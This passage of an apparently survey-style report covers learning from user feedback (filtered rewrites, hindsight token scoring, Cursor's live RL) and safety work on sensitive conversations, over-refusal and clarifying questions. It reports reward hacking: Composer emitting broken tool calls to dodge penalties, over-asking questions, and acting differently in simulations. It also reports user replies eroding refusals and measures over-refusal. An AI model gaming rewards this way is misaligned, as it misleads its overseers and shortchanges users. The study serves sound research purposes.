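Filtering mattered more than anything else. Jin and colleagues discarded any rewrite that the reward model scored below the original answer, then applied a second quality filter. The rewrites improved results by 23.4 points on real users' requests and 17.7 on the public tests with filtering, but by only 2.5 and 3.3 points without it. So a method meant to learn from users depends heavily on the reward model's scores. If that model rewards style over substance, as the judge in Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend's study seemed to, the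 filter may discard some rewrites that fixed what the user complained about.

To avoid training on ChatGPT's answers, Jin and colleagues replaced them with answers written by Llama but kept the users' messages. The users' complaints were about ChatGPT's answers, so some may not have applied to Llama's. A company using its own assistant's conversations wouldn't have this problem.

Complaints from simulated users also helped with reasoning. These identified the wrong step in a mathematical solution without correcting it, and average accuracy on four reasoning tests rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. The complaints were based on 10,000 solutions in which human experts had already located the errors, whereas real users who complain about mathematics are sometimes wrong.

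### Scoring each word in hindsight

A rewrite can change more than the user complained about. If the model corrects a date and also shortens the introduction, DPO treats both changes as improvements. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that avoids this by scoring the original answer word by word instead of writing a new one.

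Their method relies on the fact that a model can often see what was wrong with its answer once it has read the user's reply. It works in four steps:

1. The model answers a request, and the user replies.
2. The model computes the probability of each token in its answer, given only the conversation up to that point. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark.
3. It computes the same probabilities again with the user's later reply added to the prompt.
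4. Training makes tokens more likely if their probability rose with the reply in view, and less likely if it fell.

The score of token $i$ is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

$$A_i=\log\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x,o,y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}.$$

Here $x$ is the conversation before the answer, $o$ is the user's later reply, $y_i$ is the $i$-th token of the answer, and $y_{<i}$ is the part of the answer before that token.

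Suppose a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The assistant answers "YES, water is wet", and the user objects that they asked for one word. The model might originally have given the comma after YES a probability of 0.50, but only 0.02 when it can also see the objection. The comma's score is then $\log(0.02/0.50)=\log 0.04\approx-3.2$, so training makes the model much less likely to continue after YES. The probability of YES might rise from 0.90 to 0.95, a score of only about 0.05. The method therefore penalises the extra words and barely changes the correct one, whereas a single low score for the whole answer would penalise both.

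On average, this has the same effect as training the model to reproduce the probabilities it would assign if its input included the user's reply. Training one model to reproduce another's probabilities is called distillation. This method is a form of self-distillation because both sets of probabilities come from the same model, with and without the user's reply.

It also handles some irrelevant replies without a separate filter. When a user asked for an email and then typed "What is 27\*4?", the scores stayed close to zero because the question contained no feedback on the email. However, the evidence is a small set of illustrative examples, and a few unrelated replies produced weakly positive scores.

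For the main experiment, Kleine Buening and colleagues used about 14,000 real conversations from WildFeedback, a subset of WildChat that other researchers had selected for signs of feedback. These conversations contained about 50,000 answers that users replied to. The team also trained a model on 14,000 WildChat conversations picked at random. The table shows results for two sizes of Qwen3, an openly released model from Alibaba, before and after training.

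| Test | Qwen3-4B, selected | Qwen3-8B, selected | Qwen3-8B, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 37.9 → 46.1 | 49.3 → 51.9 | 49.3 → 50.7 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 81.9 → 83.2 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 83.9 → 84.5 |
| Arena-Hard (mathematics and coding) | 9.0 → 7.8 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 14.0 → 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 8.0 → 7.9 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 13.7 → 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 58.1 → 58.0 | 62.5 → 63.3 | 62.5 → 62.4 |

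With the selected conversations, the larger model improved on every test. The smaller one gained most on AlpacaEval, but its score on hard mathematics and coding problems fell from 9.0 to 7.8. Kleine Buening and colleagues think smaller models interpret users' replies less reliably, which would make the scores noisier. Two versions of another open model, Olmo3, gained at most 1.8 points on any test.

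Selecting conversations clearly helped. WildFeedback had kept only about 3% of WildChat, and with random conversations instead, the gains shrank and the mathematics and coding score fell. The improvements didn't come from copying the logged answers, which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written. Ordinary fine-tuning on those answers cut Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9.

The method can also adapt a model to one person. With a simulated user who liked short, casual summaries, the trained model beat its original version in over 85% of comparisons after 50 exchanges. When the user's preference flipped after 250 exchanges, the model reversed its behaviour. The same language model played the user and judged the results, so these figures may overstate the improvement.

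Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealised assumptions, the method trains a model towards whatever the user wants, which is the wrong goal when the assistant should refuse a request. If a user replies "stop lecturing me and just tell me", the formula treats the reply like any other correction and lowers the probability of every word in the refusal. The researchers acknowledge that the method can't by itself separate honest replies from hostile ones. They suggest adding principles to the prompt used in step 3 so that the model could discount some replies, but their main experiments don't test this.

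### Deciding where a lesson applies

Even when every user is honest, hindsight scoring could also teach the model to use bullet points with everyone because one user wanted them. Li and colleagues address this by dividing feedback into Fix, Spec and Null.

They train two small sets of extra weights, called the Generalist and the Specialist. The Generalist is trained only on Fix points, which every good answer to the request had to satisfy. Its training uses the hindsight method plus a penalty for moving away from the model's original probabilities, so that correcting one fact doesn't change the whole style. The Specialist is trained on Spec points. It takes the request and the Generalist's answer as input, and either accepts the answer or proposes a specific change. If it proposes a change, the Generalist revises its answer once. The Specialist isn't given the original complaint, so the reason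 for a change has to come from the request or the answer.

For Qwen3-8B, only 19.4% of the points in real users' feedback were labeled Fix, with 42.9% labeled Spec and 37.7% Null. A separate language model agreed with about 83% to 85% of the labels on real feedback, so roughly one in six labels was doubtful.

The selective method raised Qwen3-8B's IFEval score from 82.6 to 86.4 and its AlpacaEval result from 44.5 to 47.7, with almost no change on MMLU-Pro. Sending both Fix and Spec points to the Generalist eliminated nearly all of this improvement, with scores of 82.9 and 44.6. The Specialist also needed training examples in which the right decision was to keep the answer. Without them, the IFEval score dropped to 72.2, well below the untrained model's score.

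Li and colleagues also reran the original hindsight method on 15,000 exchanges from WildFB, another collection drawn from WildChat. The training lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 82.6 to 79.8 on IFEval and from 44.5 to 41.8 on AlpacaEval. This contradicts Kleine Buening and colleagues, who found improvements on both tests for the same model. The two teams chose their conversations differently, and Li and colleagues trained a small set of added weights. Even the untrained model scored differently in the two studies, so their test conditions also differed. Researchers also often tune their own method more carefully than a competitor's. It won't be clear whether plain hindsight training on real conversations helps or harms this model until an independent team repeats the comparison.

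Training on rewritten answers also left both of Li and colleagues' models slightly below their starting scores on all the tests of real feedback. This doesn't refute RLHI, because their version lacked the reward-model filter that Jin and colleagues had found so important, but it suggests that using RLHI without the filter is risky for a model that is already good.

The same study gives a reason to be careful with results from simulated users. A language model judged 97.0% of the simulated feedback to be fully usable, meaning relevant, supported, specific and actionable, compared with only 50.4% of the real feedback. The gap hardly shrank when the researchers compared similar kinds of task. Methods that look good with cooperative simulated users may therefore get much less usable feedback after release.

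### Learning from users every few hours

The three methods above mostly train on stored conversations. Cursor runs reinforcement learning on its coding model, Composer, while people are using it. Jackson and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours:

1. The current checkpoint works for real users, and Cursor's software records what they do with its edits and how they reply.
2. Cursor turns billions of tokens of these interactions into reward signals.
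3. Training adjusts all the model's weights.
4. The new checkpoint goes through a set of offline evaluations, and Cursor releases it if nothing important has got worse.

The short cycle keeps the data almost entirely on-policy, meaning that the answers come from the same checkpoint that is being trained. Suppose last week's version often deleted comments from people's code and users complained, but the current version has stopped doing this. More training on those complaints won't fix anything, and it may push the model into adding comments everywhere. Jackson and colleagues warn that older data makes this kind of overshooting more likely. Their reward is already noisy, and training on it takes large batches of data to show any progress.

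Li and colleagues put a limit on this error for their own version of hindsight training. If no single example can produce an update larger than $G$, then

$$\lVert g_{\text{old}}-g_{\text{current}}\rVert\le 2G\,D_{\text{TV}}.$$

The left side is the difference between the average update from old data and the average update from the current model's own answers. $D_{\text{TV}}$ runs from 0, when the two sets of partial answers have the same distribution, to 1, when they don't overlap. The possible error therefore grows as the model diverges from the version that wrote the data. In the WildChat experiments, an entirely different model wrote the answers, so the results may understate what hindsight training could do with a company's own fresh conversations.

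Cursor A/B tested the results of its cycle on Composer 1.5 and found modest improvements on measures that matter to programmers. Edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. But Cursor doesn't give sample sizes or margins of error, or say whether the first two figures are relative changes or percentage points. Faster responses may also have pleased users, so it's harder to tell how much the edits themselves improved.

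#### The broken tool call

Composer also learned to avoid negative rewards. To read a file or run a command, it makes a tool call, an instruction in a fixed format that other software carries out. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. On tasks it was likely to fail, Composer began making invalid calls, because these never led to a negative reward.

Training made Composer's proper attempts less likely when they failed, but it dropped examples containing broken calls, so it never discouraged those calls. Over many updates, they would become relatively more common on hard tasks, even if Composer had nothing like a plan. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

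#### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk in production, because the model can exploit every part of the system that collects and scores feedback. But they argue that cheating is also harder to get away with there. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users have work to finish and will notice the cheating, so each attempt serves as a bug report.

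This argument has some merit. Federico Cassano, the research lead for the later Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes distinguish a simulated environment from a real one and tries tricks in the simulation to raise its reward. Training on real work removes that difference. A programmer can also run the code, and code that doesn't work probably won't stay in the project for long.

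Cursor's examples give the argument less support. Users who received broken tool calls may well have been annoyed, but their annoyance didn't affect the reward because Cursor had discarded those examples. In another case, Composer avoided risky edits by asking too many clarifying questions, and Cursor says it caught this through monitoring. Engineers found the problem by tracking the rate of edits, which they could also have done in a simulation.

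Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training in simulated coding sessions. The team noticed that the model had started to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments or to use only the terminal and ignore its other tools. They monitored for such behaviour and sometimes added rewards to correct it. So a simulated score isn't the only way to detect cheating, as Jackson and colleagues' argument implies.

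The heart reactions Meta collected are the clearest counterexample. Real users saw the unnecessary goodbyes, and the model version that produced the most of them still received 28% more hearts. Han and colleagues discovered the problem by reading responses. Jackson and colleagues write that if the reward captures what users want, improving it must produce a better model. That is true by definition, but it leaves open whether the reward does capture what users want.

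Real users are therefore good at catching cheating when it causes a failure that they can see quickly and that the company records correctly, but much worse when the failure feels pleasant or appears late. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so code that works today and fails next month could still earn a good reward.

As tasks get longer, Jackson and colleagues expect users to respond less often, but each response should be more informative because it judges a finished piece of work. Judging a whole task also makes it harder to tell which step caused a failure. For Composer 2.5, Cursor addressed this by supplementing the reward for the whole task with written feedback on particular mistakes, such as a bad tool call or a confusing explanation. Hindsight scoring addresses the same problem within a single answer.

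### How the methods compare

| Method | Data needed | Speed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on ratings | A very large number of rated messages, including 100,000 hearts at Meta | One to two days to train the chatbot, after collecting the ratings | Rewards anything that tends to accompany a good rating, such as a farewell |
| Rewriting after complaints | Conversations with complaints, plus a reward model to filter the rewrites | Batches of stored conversations, with a new answer to write for each complaint | Gains little without the filter, which brings in its own idea of quality |
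| Hindsight scoring | Conversations in which the user replied, about 14,000 in the main test | Can update after each reply, though tests on real conversations used stored ones | Can't separate honest from hostile replies, and results on real data conflict |
| Reinforcement learning in production | Billions of fresh tokens in each cycle | About five hours | Exploits mistakes in how the company records and scores behaviour |

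A small company wouldn't have enough traffic to run Cursor's cycle, but it could use complaints or hindsight scoring, which need far fewer conversations. Selecting where each lesson applies makes hindsight scoring safer for other users but takes more processing. For a company with plenty of users, the best choice depends largely on whether those users can check the result. When a programmer keeps an edit, that is decent evidence it was useful, but a heart reaction to medical advice mostly shows that the reader liked it.

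## Improving safety from rare high-risk conversations

Users sometimes rate harmful answers highly. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs, make moral judgements for them or take over their personal decisions. The most common kind of severe case appeared in fewer than one in a thousand of the 1.5 million conversations they analysed. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did conversations in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice and, in many cases, already regretted it. Ratings can therefore miss harm that users haven't noticed, such as becoming convinced of a conspiracy theory.

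A reward model may not correct this. Sharma and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 responses to each of 360 artificial prompts, then used a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses to pick the best. Choosing from more responses made little difference to how often the selected response was harmful. The prompts were designed to provoke harmful responses and the automated grader was noisy, so this is weak evidence about ordinary use.

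Ratings of dangerous conversations are also scarce. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If users rated those messages as rarely as Meta AI's users gave hearts, a company would get about one such rating per ten million messages. Meta's model for predicting hearts also scored valid refusals too low. To improve safety, companies therefore need experts to define good and bad responses and automated systems to search live traffic for high-risk conversations.

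### Written definitions and expert review

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes an update to ChatGPT's default model, a version of GPT-5, that the company released on 3 October 2025. The work had five steps:

1. Define the problem by mapping the different kinds of harm.
2. Measure it with tests, data from real conversations and user research.
3. Have outside mental health and safety experts review the definitions and policies.
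4. Retrain the model and change the product to reduce the risks.
5. Measure again, and repeat the work where necessary.

OpenAI writes the definitions as detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies. They describe what sensitive conversations look like and how the model should and shouldn't respond. The guide on emotional reliance, for example, distinguishes healthy use from an exclusive attachment that damages someone's relationships or obligations.

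*Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) gives a public example of such definitions, written as yes-or-no questions about responses to people with psychosis. One question is whether the response validates a delusion, and another is whether it labels the user as paranoid or tries to diagnose them. If a user believes the neighbours are spying on them, agreeing fails the first test and calling the user delusional fails the second. Developers couldn't tell from a thumbs-down which mistake the model had made.

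More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners helped OpenAI by writing ideal responses, rating the safety of responses from different models and advising on the approach. The company also changed the product by expanding access to crisis hotlines, adding reminders to take breaks and moving sensitive conversations to safer models.

### Finding one message in ten thousand

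OpenAI's estimates of how common these conversations are depend on automated detection. It estimates that in a given week, 0.07% of active users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap. Sharma and colleagues cite a figure of more than 800 million weekly users, which would mean at least 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the other two.

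The detector has to find these people's messages among many harmless ones that resemble them, such as a nurse's question about overdoses or a scene from a crime novel. Suppose that a detector catches 99% of real cases, which is its sensitivity, and correctly passes 99.9% of everything else, which is its specificity. At a prevalence of 0.01%, a million messages contain 100 real cases, and the detector finds 99 of them. It also flags 0.1% of the other 999,900 messages, which is about 1,000 false alarms. The share of its flags that are right is

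$$\frac{99}{99+1000}\approx 9\%.$$

A very accurate detector is therefore wrong about ten of every eleven messages it flags. These false alarms also make prevalence hard to estimate, since the detector flags about 1,099 messages when there are only 100 real cases. A company can subtract the false alarms it expects, but if it assumes a false-alarm rate of 0.09% when the true rate is 0.1%, it will subtract 900 instead of 1,000 and estimate about 200 cases, twice the true number. OpenAI acknowledges that small differences in measurement can change its estimates significantly, and that it has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of real cases.

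A second check helps a lot. If reviewers correctly judged 95% of the real cases and 95% of the false alarms, they would keep 94 real cases and 50 false alarms, so about 65% of the remaining flags would be right. This optimistically assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated to the detector's, but both might mistake the same crime novel for a real case.

False alarms matter more for some uses than others. Adding a helpline number to a reply does little harm, but training on unreviewed flags could teach the model to respond to novelists as if they were patients. Missed cases are harder to notice. If the detector never finds a certain kind of conversation, developers can't train on it or tell from their measurements whether the model still handles it badly.

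### What the October update changed

The table gives OpenAI's own results. "Bad responses" are those that didn't fully comply with its written definitions. The automated scores show the share of responses that complied before and after the update, in tests on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area.

| Area | Share of messages | Fall in bad responses, live traffic | Automated score | Fall in undesired responses, judged by clinicians |
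|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 0.01% | 65% | 27% → 92% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.05% | 65% | 77% → 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.03% | About 80% | 50% → 97% | 42% |

The clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 responses and compared the new model with GPT-4o. The automated scores and the reductions in live traffic are measured against the 15 August version of GPT-5 instead. The clinicians' results therefore don't show how much the October update improved on the August version.

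The live results are the most relevant to users, but OpenAI doesn't say how often the model responded badly before or after the change. A fall of 65% could mean going from 20% to 7%, or from 2% to 0.7%. The figure also covers only conversations the company detected. For suicide and self-harm, OpenAI attributes the fall to its additional safeguards as well as to the improved model, so retraining doesn't account for all of it. A randomised A/B test would be more convincing, but it would need a very large number of users because these conversations are so rare.

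The automated scores rose the most, partly because OpenAI built the tests from cases where its existing models weren't yet responding well. That selection favours any successor with different weaknesses. The scores help track progress on hard cases, but the company warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic.

Clinicians also sometimes disagree about what a good response is, and OpenAI found that their verdicts matched 71% to 77% of the time. Suppose that every response has a correct verdict and each clinician independently reaches it with probability $r$. Two clinicians then agree with probability $r^2+(1-r)^2$, so 74% agreement implies that each is right about 85% of the time. A score of 92% means that the model nearly always follows OpenAI's rules as the grader applies them, but a given clinician may still object to some of those responses.

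The update made the model slightly worse in some other areas. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions, fell from 46% to 44%, while the hallucination rate rose from 49% to 52%. With that many questions, a three-point rise is probably not due to chance. The model's safety score on extremism also fell from 93.3% to 92.5%, although its scores improved in all the other categories of disallowed text.

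### What outside tests have found since

About a month after OpenAI published these results, psychologists from King's College London and the Association of Clinical Psychologists UK reported that the free version of ChatGPT-5 still gave dangerous advice to people in distress, according to eWeek's *New Research Warns ChatGPT-5 Still Gives Dangerous Advice to Mentally Ill Users* (2025). OECD's *ChatGPT-5 Provides Unsafe Mental Health Advice, UK Study Finds* (2025) records that the chatbot failed to flag risky behaviour and encouraged delusional beliefs. This is good evidence that failures still happened, but it doesn't show how common they were.

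A later study, *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), compared several models on the same real conversations. The transcripts came from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. Each model wrote a new reply to every user message in 589 excerpts, and another model judged the replies against written definitions of 16 behaviours.

GPT-4o showed delusional behaviours, such as endorsing a user's delusion, at a rate of 50.3%, compared with 15.6% for the newer GPT-5.4. Behaviours that facilitated harm fell from 6.7% to below 1%. This supports OpenAI's claim of progress since GPT-4o, but GPT-5.4 came out after the October update, and the study can't isolate the update's effect. Progress wasn't steady, since the older GPT-4 Turbo had a lower rate of delusional behaviours than GPT-4o, at 32.3%. The automated judge matched human labels 77.9% of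 the time overall, so small differences between models aren't very informative.

Long conversations remained a problem. When Moore and colleagues gave a model 350 additional earlier messages, it failed to discourage self-harm by users with suicidal thoughts 41.1% of the time, up from 30.0%. OpenAI had reported over 95% reliability in its own long conversations. These results may be compatible, because OpenAI's published comparison concerns requests for self-harm instructions, and withholding instructions is easier than discouraging someone. Moore and colleagues also tested models through an application programming interface (API) for software developers, which lacks some of the ChatGPT app's safeguards.

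*Beyond Simulations* (2026) found no steady improvement across OpenAI's later models. On its self-harm and suicide test, 12% of GPT-5's responses were harmful, compared with 44% for GPT-5.1 and 29% for GPT-5.2. The study favours Ash, the mental health chatbot it examines, so its comparisons between Ash and other products may be biased. That bias is less likely to affect the ranking of OpenAI's own models.

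A chatbot can respond very differently through its app than through its API. Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, sent 30 questions to five chatbots, 100 times each through the API and 100 times each through the app. For the questions that clinicians had rated most dangerous, 24.8% of API responses answered directly, compared with 4.6% of app responses. ChatGPT was an exception, since its app answered 35 of 600 such questions directly and its API answered 1 of 600. API tests therefore can't replace tests of the app people use, even as a worst-case estimate.

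### Answering only the safe part

Many risky requests have an unclear purpose but show no sign of distress. For example, a user who asks for an audit report from a coworker's locked folder may be trying to help or may be snooping. Developers have traditionally trained models to judge which is more likely, then either answer fully or refuse. This makes the outcome depend too much on wording, because a snoop who sounds professional can get the whole report while a well-meaning colleague who phrases the request badly is refused.

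*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the alternative that OpenAI used for GPT-5. Training focuses on whether the response is safe instead of whether the user seems trustworthy. The model learns to choose between answering a harmless request fully, giving general guidance without the dangerous details, and refusing with a brief explanation and alternatives.

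In supervised fine-tuning, a model receives the request and the relevant written policy, reasons about both and answers. Another model removes unsafe examples. The developers then train on the request, the reasoning and the answer without the policy, so that the trained model learns to apply the policy when it isn't in the prompt.

In reinforcement learning, one reward model scores safety $s$ and another scores helpfulness $h$, both from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

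$$r=h\cdot s.$$

Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as a safer way to reach the user's goal. With invented scores, the request about Dana's folder might come out like this:

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain how to get past the lock | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| "I can't help with that." | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Draft a message asking Dana or the IT department for access | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

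Because the scores are multiplied, a response with a safety score of zero earns nothing, however helpful it is. A bare refusal also earns little, so the model has an incentive to find something useful it can safely offer. OpenAI changed its policy on wrongdoing to match. Whether a response is acceptable now depends mainly on whether it would make a harmful act materially easier, and general information is often acceptable. The model should still refuse if the user states a clear intention to cause harm.

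To isolate the effect of this training, Yuan and colleagues built two models that differed only in their safety training and tested both on about 9,000 real ChatGPT prompts about sensitive subjects, with identifying details removed. The model trained with safe completion was safer on requests with an unclear purpose and about as safe as the other model on plainly harmless or malicious ones. Among safe responses to malicious requests, its helpfulness was more than a point higher on a four-point scale, mostly because it offered cautions and alternatives where the other model refused.

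People who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy also compared the two models on 2,000 of the real prompts. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found its responses more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model's in 30%, with the rest tied. Its mistakes were also less serious, with a third fewer responses rated clearly unsafe. This is stronger evidence than the comparison between GPT-5 and o3, which differed in many other ways, though OpenAI ran the study itself.

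Safe completion is weak against someone who asks for harmless-looking pieces one at a time. Each reply might be safe by itself, but together the replies reveal what the model should have withheld.

### Using earlier messages and conversations

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a May 2026 update that addresses part of this problem. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to connect earlier signs of suicide, self-harm or intended violence in a conversation with a later request that looks ordinary. For example, a question about how a medicine works calls for more care if the user said an hour earlier that they wanted to die.

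The earlier sign may be in a different conversation. For these cases, a separate model writes a safety summary, a short factual note about what the user said that may matter later. OpenAI says it creates these notes only in rare, high-risk situations, keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. Mental health professionals advised on when to write one and how long ChatGPT should consider it. The summaries are separate from ChatGPT's ordinary saved memory.

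In tests meant to resemble high-risk situations, safe responses within long conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. When the warning signs came from another conversation, the gains on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, were 39% for suicide and self-harm and 52% for harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates. If these are relative changes, a 50% improvement could take a model from 60% safe responses to 90%, or from 20% to 30%.

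The notes can be wrong. In more than 4,000 evaluations, they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy. An error that would once have ended with the conversation can now affect the next one. For example, if a novelist asks about a character's overdose and the note records it as the user's own plan, ChatGPT might respond with crisis advice when the novelist asks a week later about the dose of their own painkillers.

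OpenAI tested for harm to ordinary users and found no meaningful preference between everyday responses written with and without the summaries. That is reassuring about most conversations, but it gives little evidence about people whom the system wrongly suspects, because they are such a tiny share of users that even a serious effect on them would barely change an average. A better test would follow people with mistaken summaries and measure how often ChatGPT mishandled their innocent requests.

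Looking for danger across conversations also reduces privacy, because the company has to analyse what people say and keep some of it. OpenAI's European privacy policy allows it to monitor any content on its services to prevent misuse. Someone who knows this may be less willing to mention suicidal thoughts, which would make the danger harder to detect.

OpenAI is developing a more private system for some business customers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* (2026) describes how it searches related interactions for patterns of misuse and sends OpenAI a limited signal about the type of activity, without revealing the prompts or responses. Customers can investigate an alert themselves and appeal. But The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* points out that OpenAI has given few details about how the system will handle false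 positives. Those details matter a great deal because so few messages involve real misuse.

### Retraining filters on new misuse

Companies also use filters to catch misuse that the main model might miss. People who want to get around a filter keep changing their approach, so its developers have to keep updating it. Companies publish little about how they do this, but the usual way to update any such classifier is fairly simple:

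1. Investigators confirm that a group of conversations shows a new kind of misuse and write a definition of it.
2. Reviewers label examples, along with harmless messages on the same subject. Without the harmless ones, the filter may learn to block the whole subject.
3. Developers retrain the filter on both old and new examples, so that it doesn't get worse at catching earlier kinds of misuse.
4. They test it on recent messages that they kept out of training and choose how high a score a message needs before the filter flags it.
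5. They run the new filter alongside the old one without letting it block anything, check where the two disagree, and then release it.

The harmless examples in step 2 are especially valuable when misuse is rare. Suppose retraining cuts the false-alarm rate in the earlier calculation from 0.1% to 0.01% but lowers sensitivity from 99% to 90%. The filter now finds 90 of the 100 real cases and raises about 100 false alarms, so 47% of its flags are right instead of 9%. Whether this improvement is worth missing nine more cases depends on how dangerous they are.

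Developers can't rely on a safety filter's flags to find new kinds of misuse, because the filter flags only what it can already detect. Random samples avoid this bias, but at a prevalence of 0.01%, reviewers would have to read about 10,000 messages to find one case. It's more practical to combine a small random sample with user reports and messages that scored just below the filter's threshold. Grouping conversations by topic, as Anthropic does with Clio, can also help.

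Some misuse isn't visible in any single message. According to BGR's *OpenAI Monitors ChatGPT Chats To Keep Everyone Safe*, OpenAI says that a request to translate a text, modify code or build a website may be innocent or part of an abusive scheme, and it looks for patterns of behaviour in these cases. This should avoid flagging many innocent users, but it requires the company to analyse more of each person's activity.

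### Measuring and correcting over-refusal

Safety training can also make a model refuse too much. The safety scores in OpenAI's October addendum count responses that contain no disallowed content, so a model that refused every request would score very well. In a post that month, quoted by HODL FM, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT's restrictions had made it less useful or enjoyable for many people without mental health problems.

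The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless but risky-looking requests that a model refuses. Anthropic divides its artificial tests on suicide and self-harm into requests that are clearly concerning, benign or ambiguous. Benign requests include questions about suicide prevention research, which a model plainly should not refuse.

Yuan and colleagues sorted their real ChatGPT prompts by apparent intent and scored helpfulness separately for each group. Their classifier sometimes labelled a request malicious when its purpose was only unclear. This could hide some over-refusal, because a legitimate request labelled malicious no longer counts as one the model should have answered.

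A company can also sample live refusals and have reviewers decide which requests were harmless. This gives the share of refusals that were mistaken, which is different from the over-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the model refused. If 300 of 1,000 refusals were mistaken and users sent a million harmless requests in the same period, the over-refusal rate is only 0.03%. But if 600 of those harmless requests were about overdose prevention and they included all 300 mistakes, the model wrongly refused half the requests on that subject. Developers therefore need to measure over-refusal by subject as well as overall.

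When reviewers find a mistaken refusal, they can write a helpful answer and train the model to prefer it. They should also include similar requests that the model should still refuse, or the model may become more permissive in general. Developers must then rerun both the safety and over-refusal tests, since fixing one problem can easily worsen the other. If many mistakes share a cause, it may be better to rewrite the policy, as OpenAI did when it stopped treating any resemblance to a request for advice on wrongdoing as a reason to refuse.

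Refusing to engage with someone in crisis may itself do harm, as Cantor and colleagues note. Their test prompts included two plain requests for advice about suicidal thoughts, to which a direct answer would normally give crisis contacts and encourage the person to seek help. ChatGPT's app answered directly 191 of 200 times. Grok, xAI's chatbot, did so all 200 times through its API but never through its app.

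Chatbots have particular trouble when suicide risk is moderate or unclear. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review of mostly older models, found that they did adequately when the risk was very low or very high but failed in between. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* suggests one reason. Three clinicians each rated 90 chatbot conversations on several skills, giving 270 ratings per skill. They gave only 4 ratings of high potential for harm for failing to notice a possible risk, but 144 for failing to confirm whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was currently unsafe. In most of these cases, the chatbot had probably noticed that something was wrong but didn't ask about it.

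## Learning when to ask about an ambiguous request

Assistants also often fail to ask about ambiguous requests outside conversations about suicide. When a user types "Summarise the report" with two reports open, an assistant can ask which one the user means, summarise the sales report and say it assumed the user meant that one, or summarise the sales report as if the request were clear.

### When a question is worth its cost

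Suppose that a right answer is worth 1 to the user, a wrong answer is worth 0, and answering a clarifying question subtracts 0.2 for the user's time and patience. If the most likely reading has probability $p$, answering immediately is worth $p$ on average. Asking is worth $1-0.2=0.8$, because the user's reply makes the intended reading clear. The assistant should therefore ask when $p$ is below 0.8. For example, it should ask if 70% of users in this position mean the sales report, but not if 90% do, because the question would then waste most people's time.

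When an assistant states its assumption, a wrong guess does less harm because the user can see it and correct it. Suppose the right summary is worth 1, reading a wrong one and requesting another subtracts 0.5, and reading the extra sentence always subtracts 0.02. If the guess is right with probability $p$, stating the assumption has an expected value of $1-0.5(1-p)-0.02$.

| Probability of the likeliest reading | Ask | State an assumption | Just answer |
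|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | **0.80** | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 0.80 | **0.83** | 0.70 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | **0.93** | 0.90 |
| 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.975 | **0.99** |

With these invented numbers, the assistant should ask when $p$ is below 0.64, state its assumption between 0.64 and 0.96, and simply answer above that. Stating an assumption works only when mistakes are easy to undo. For example, if the assistant has to delete one of two folders, telling the user afterwards which one it chose doesn't help much.

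M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, give a general formula for the value of asking a question $a$ after a conversation $h$:

$$V(a\mid h)=\mathbb{E}_{o}\left[\max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y)\mid h,a,o]\right]-\max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y)\mid h].$$

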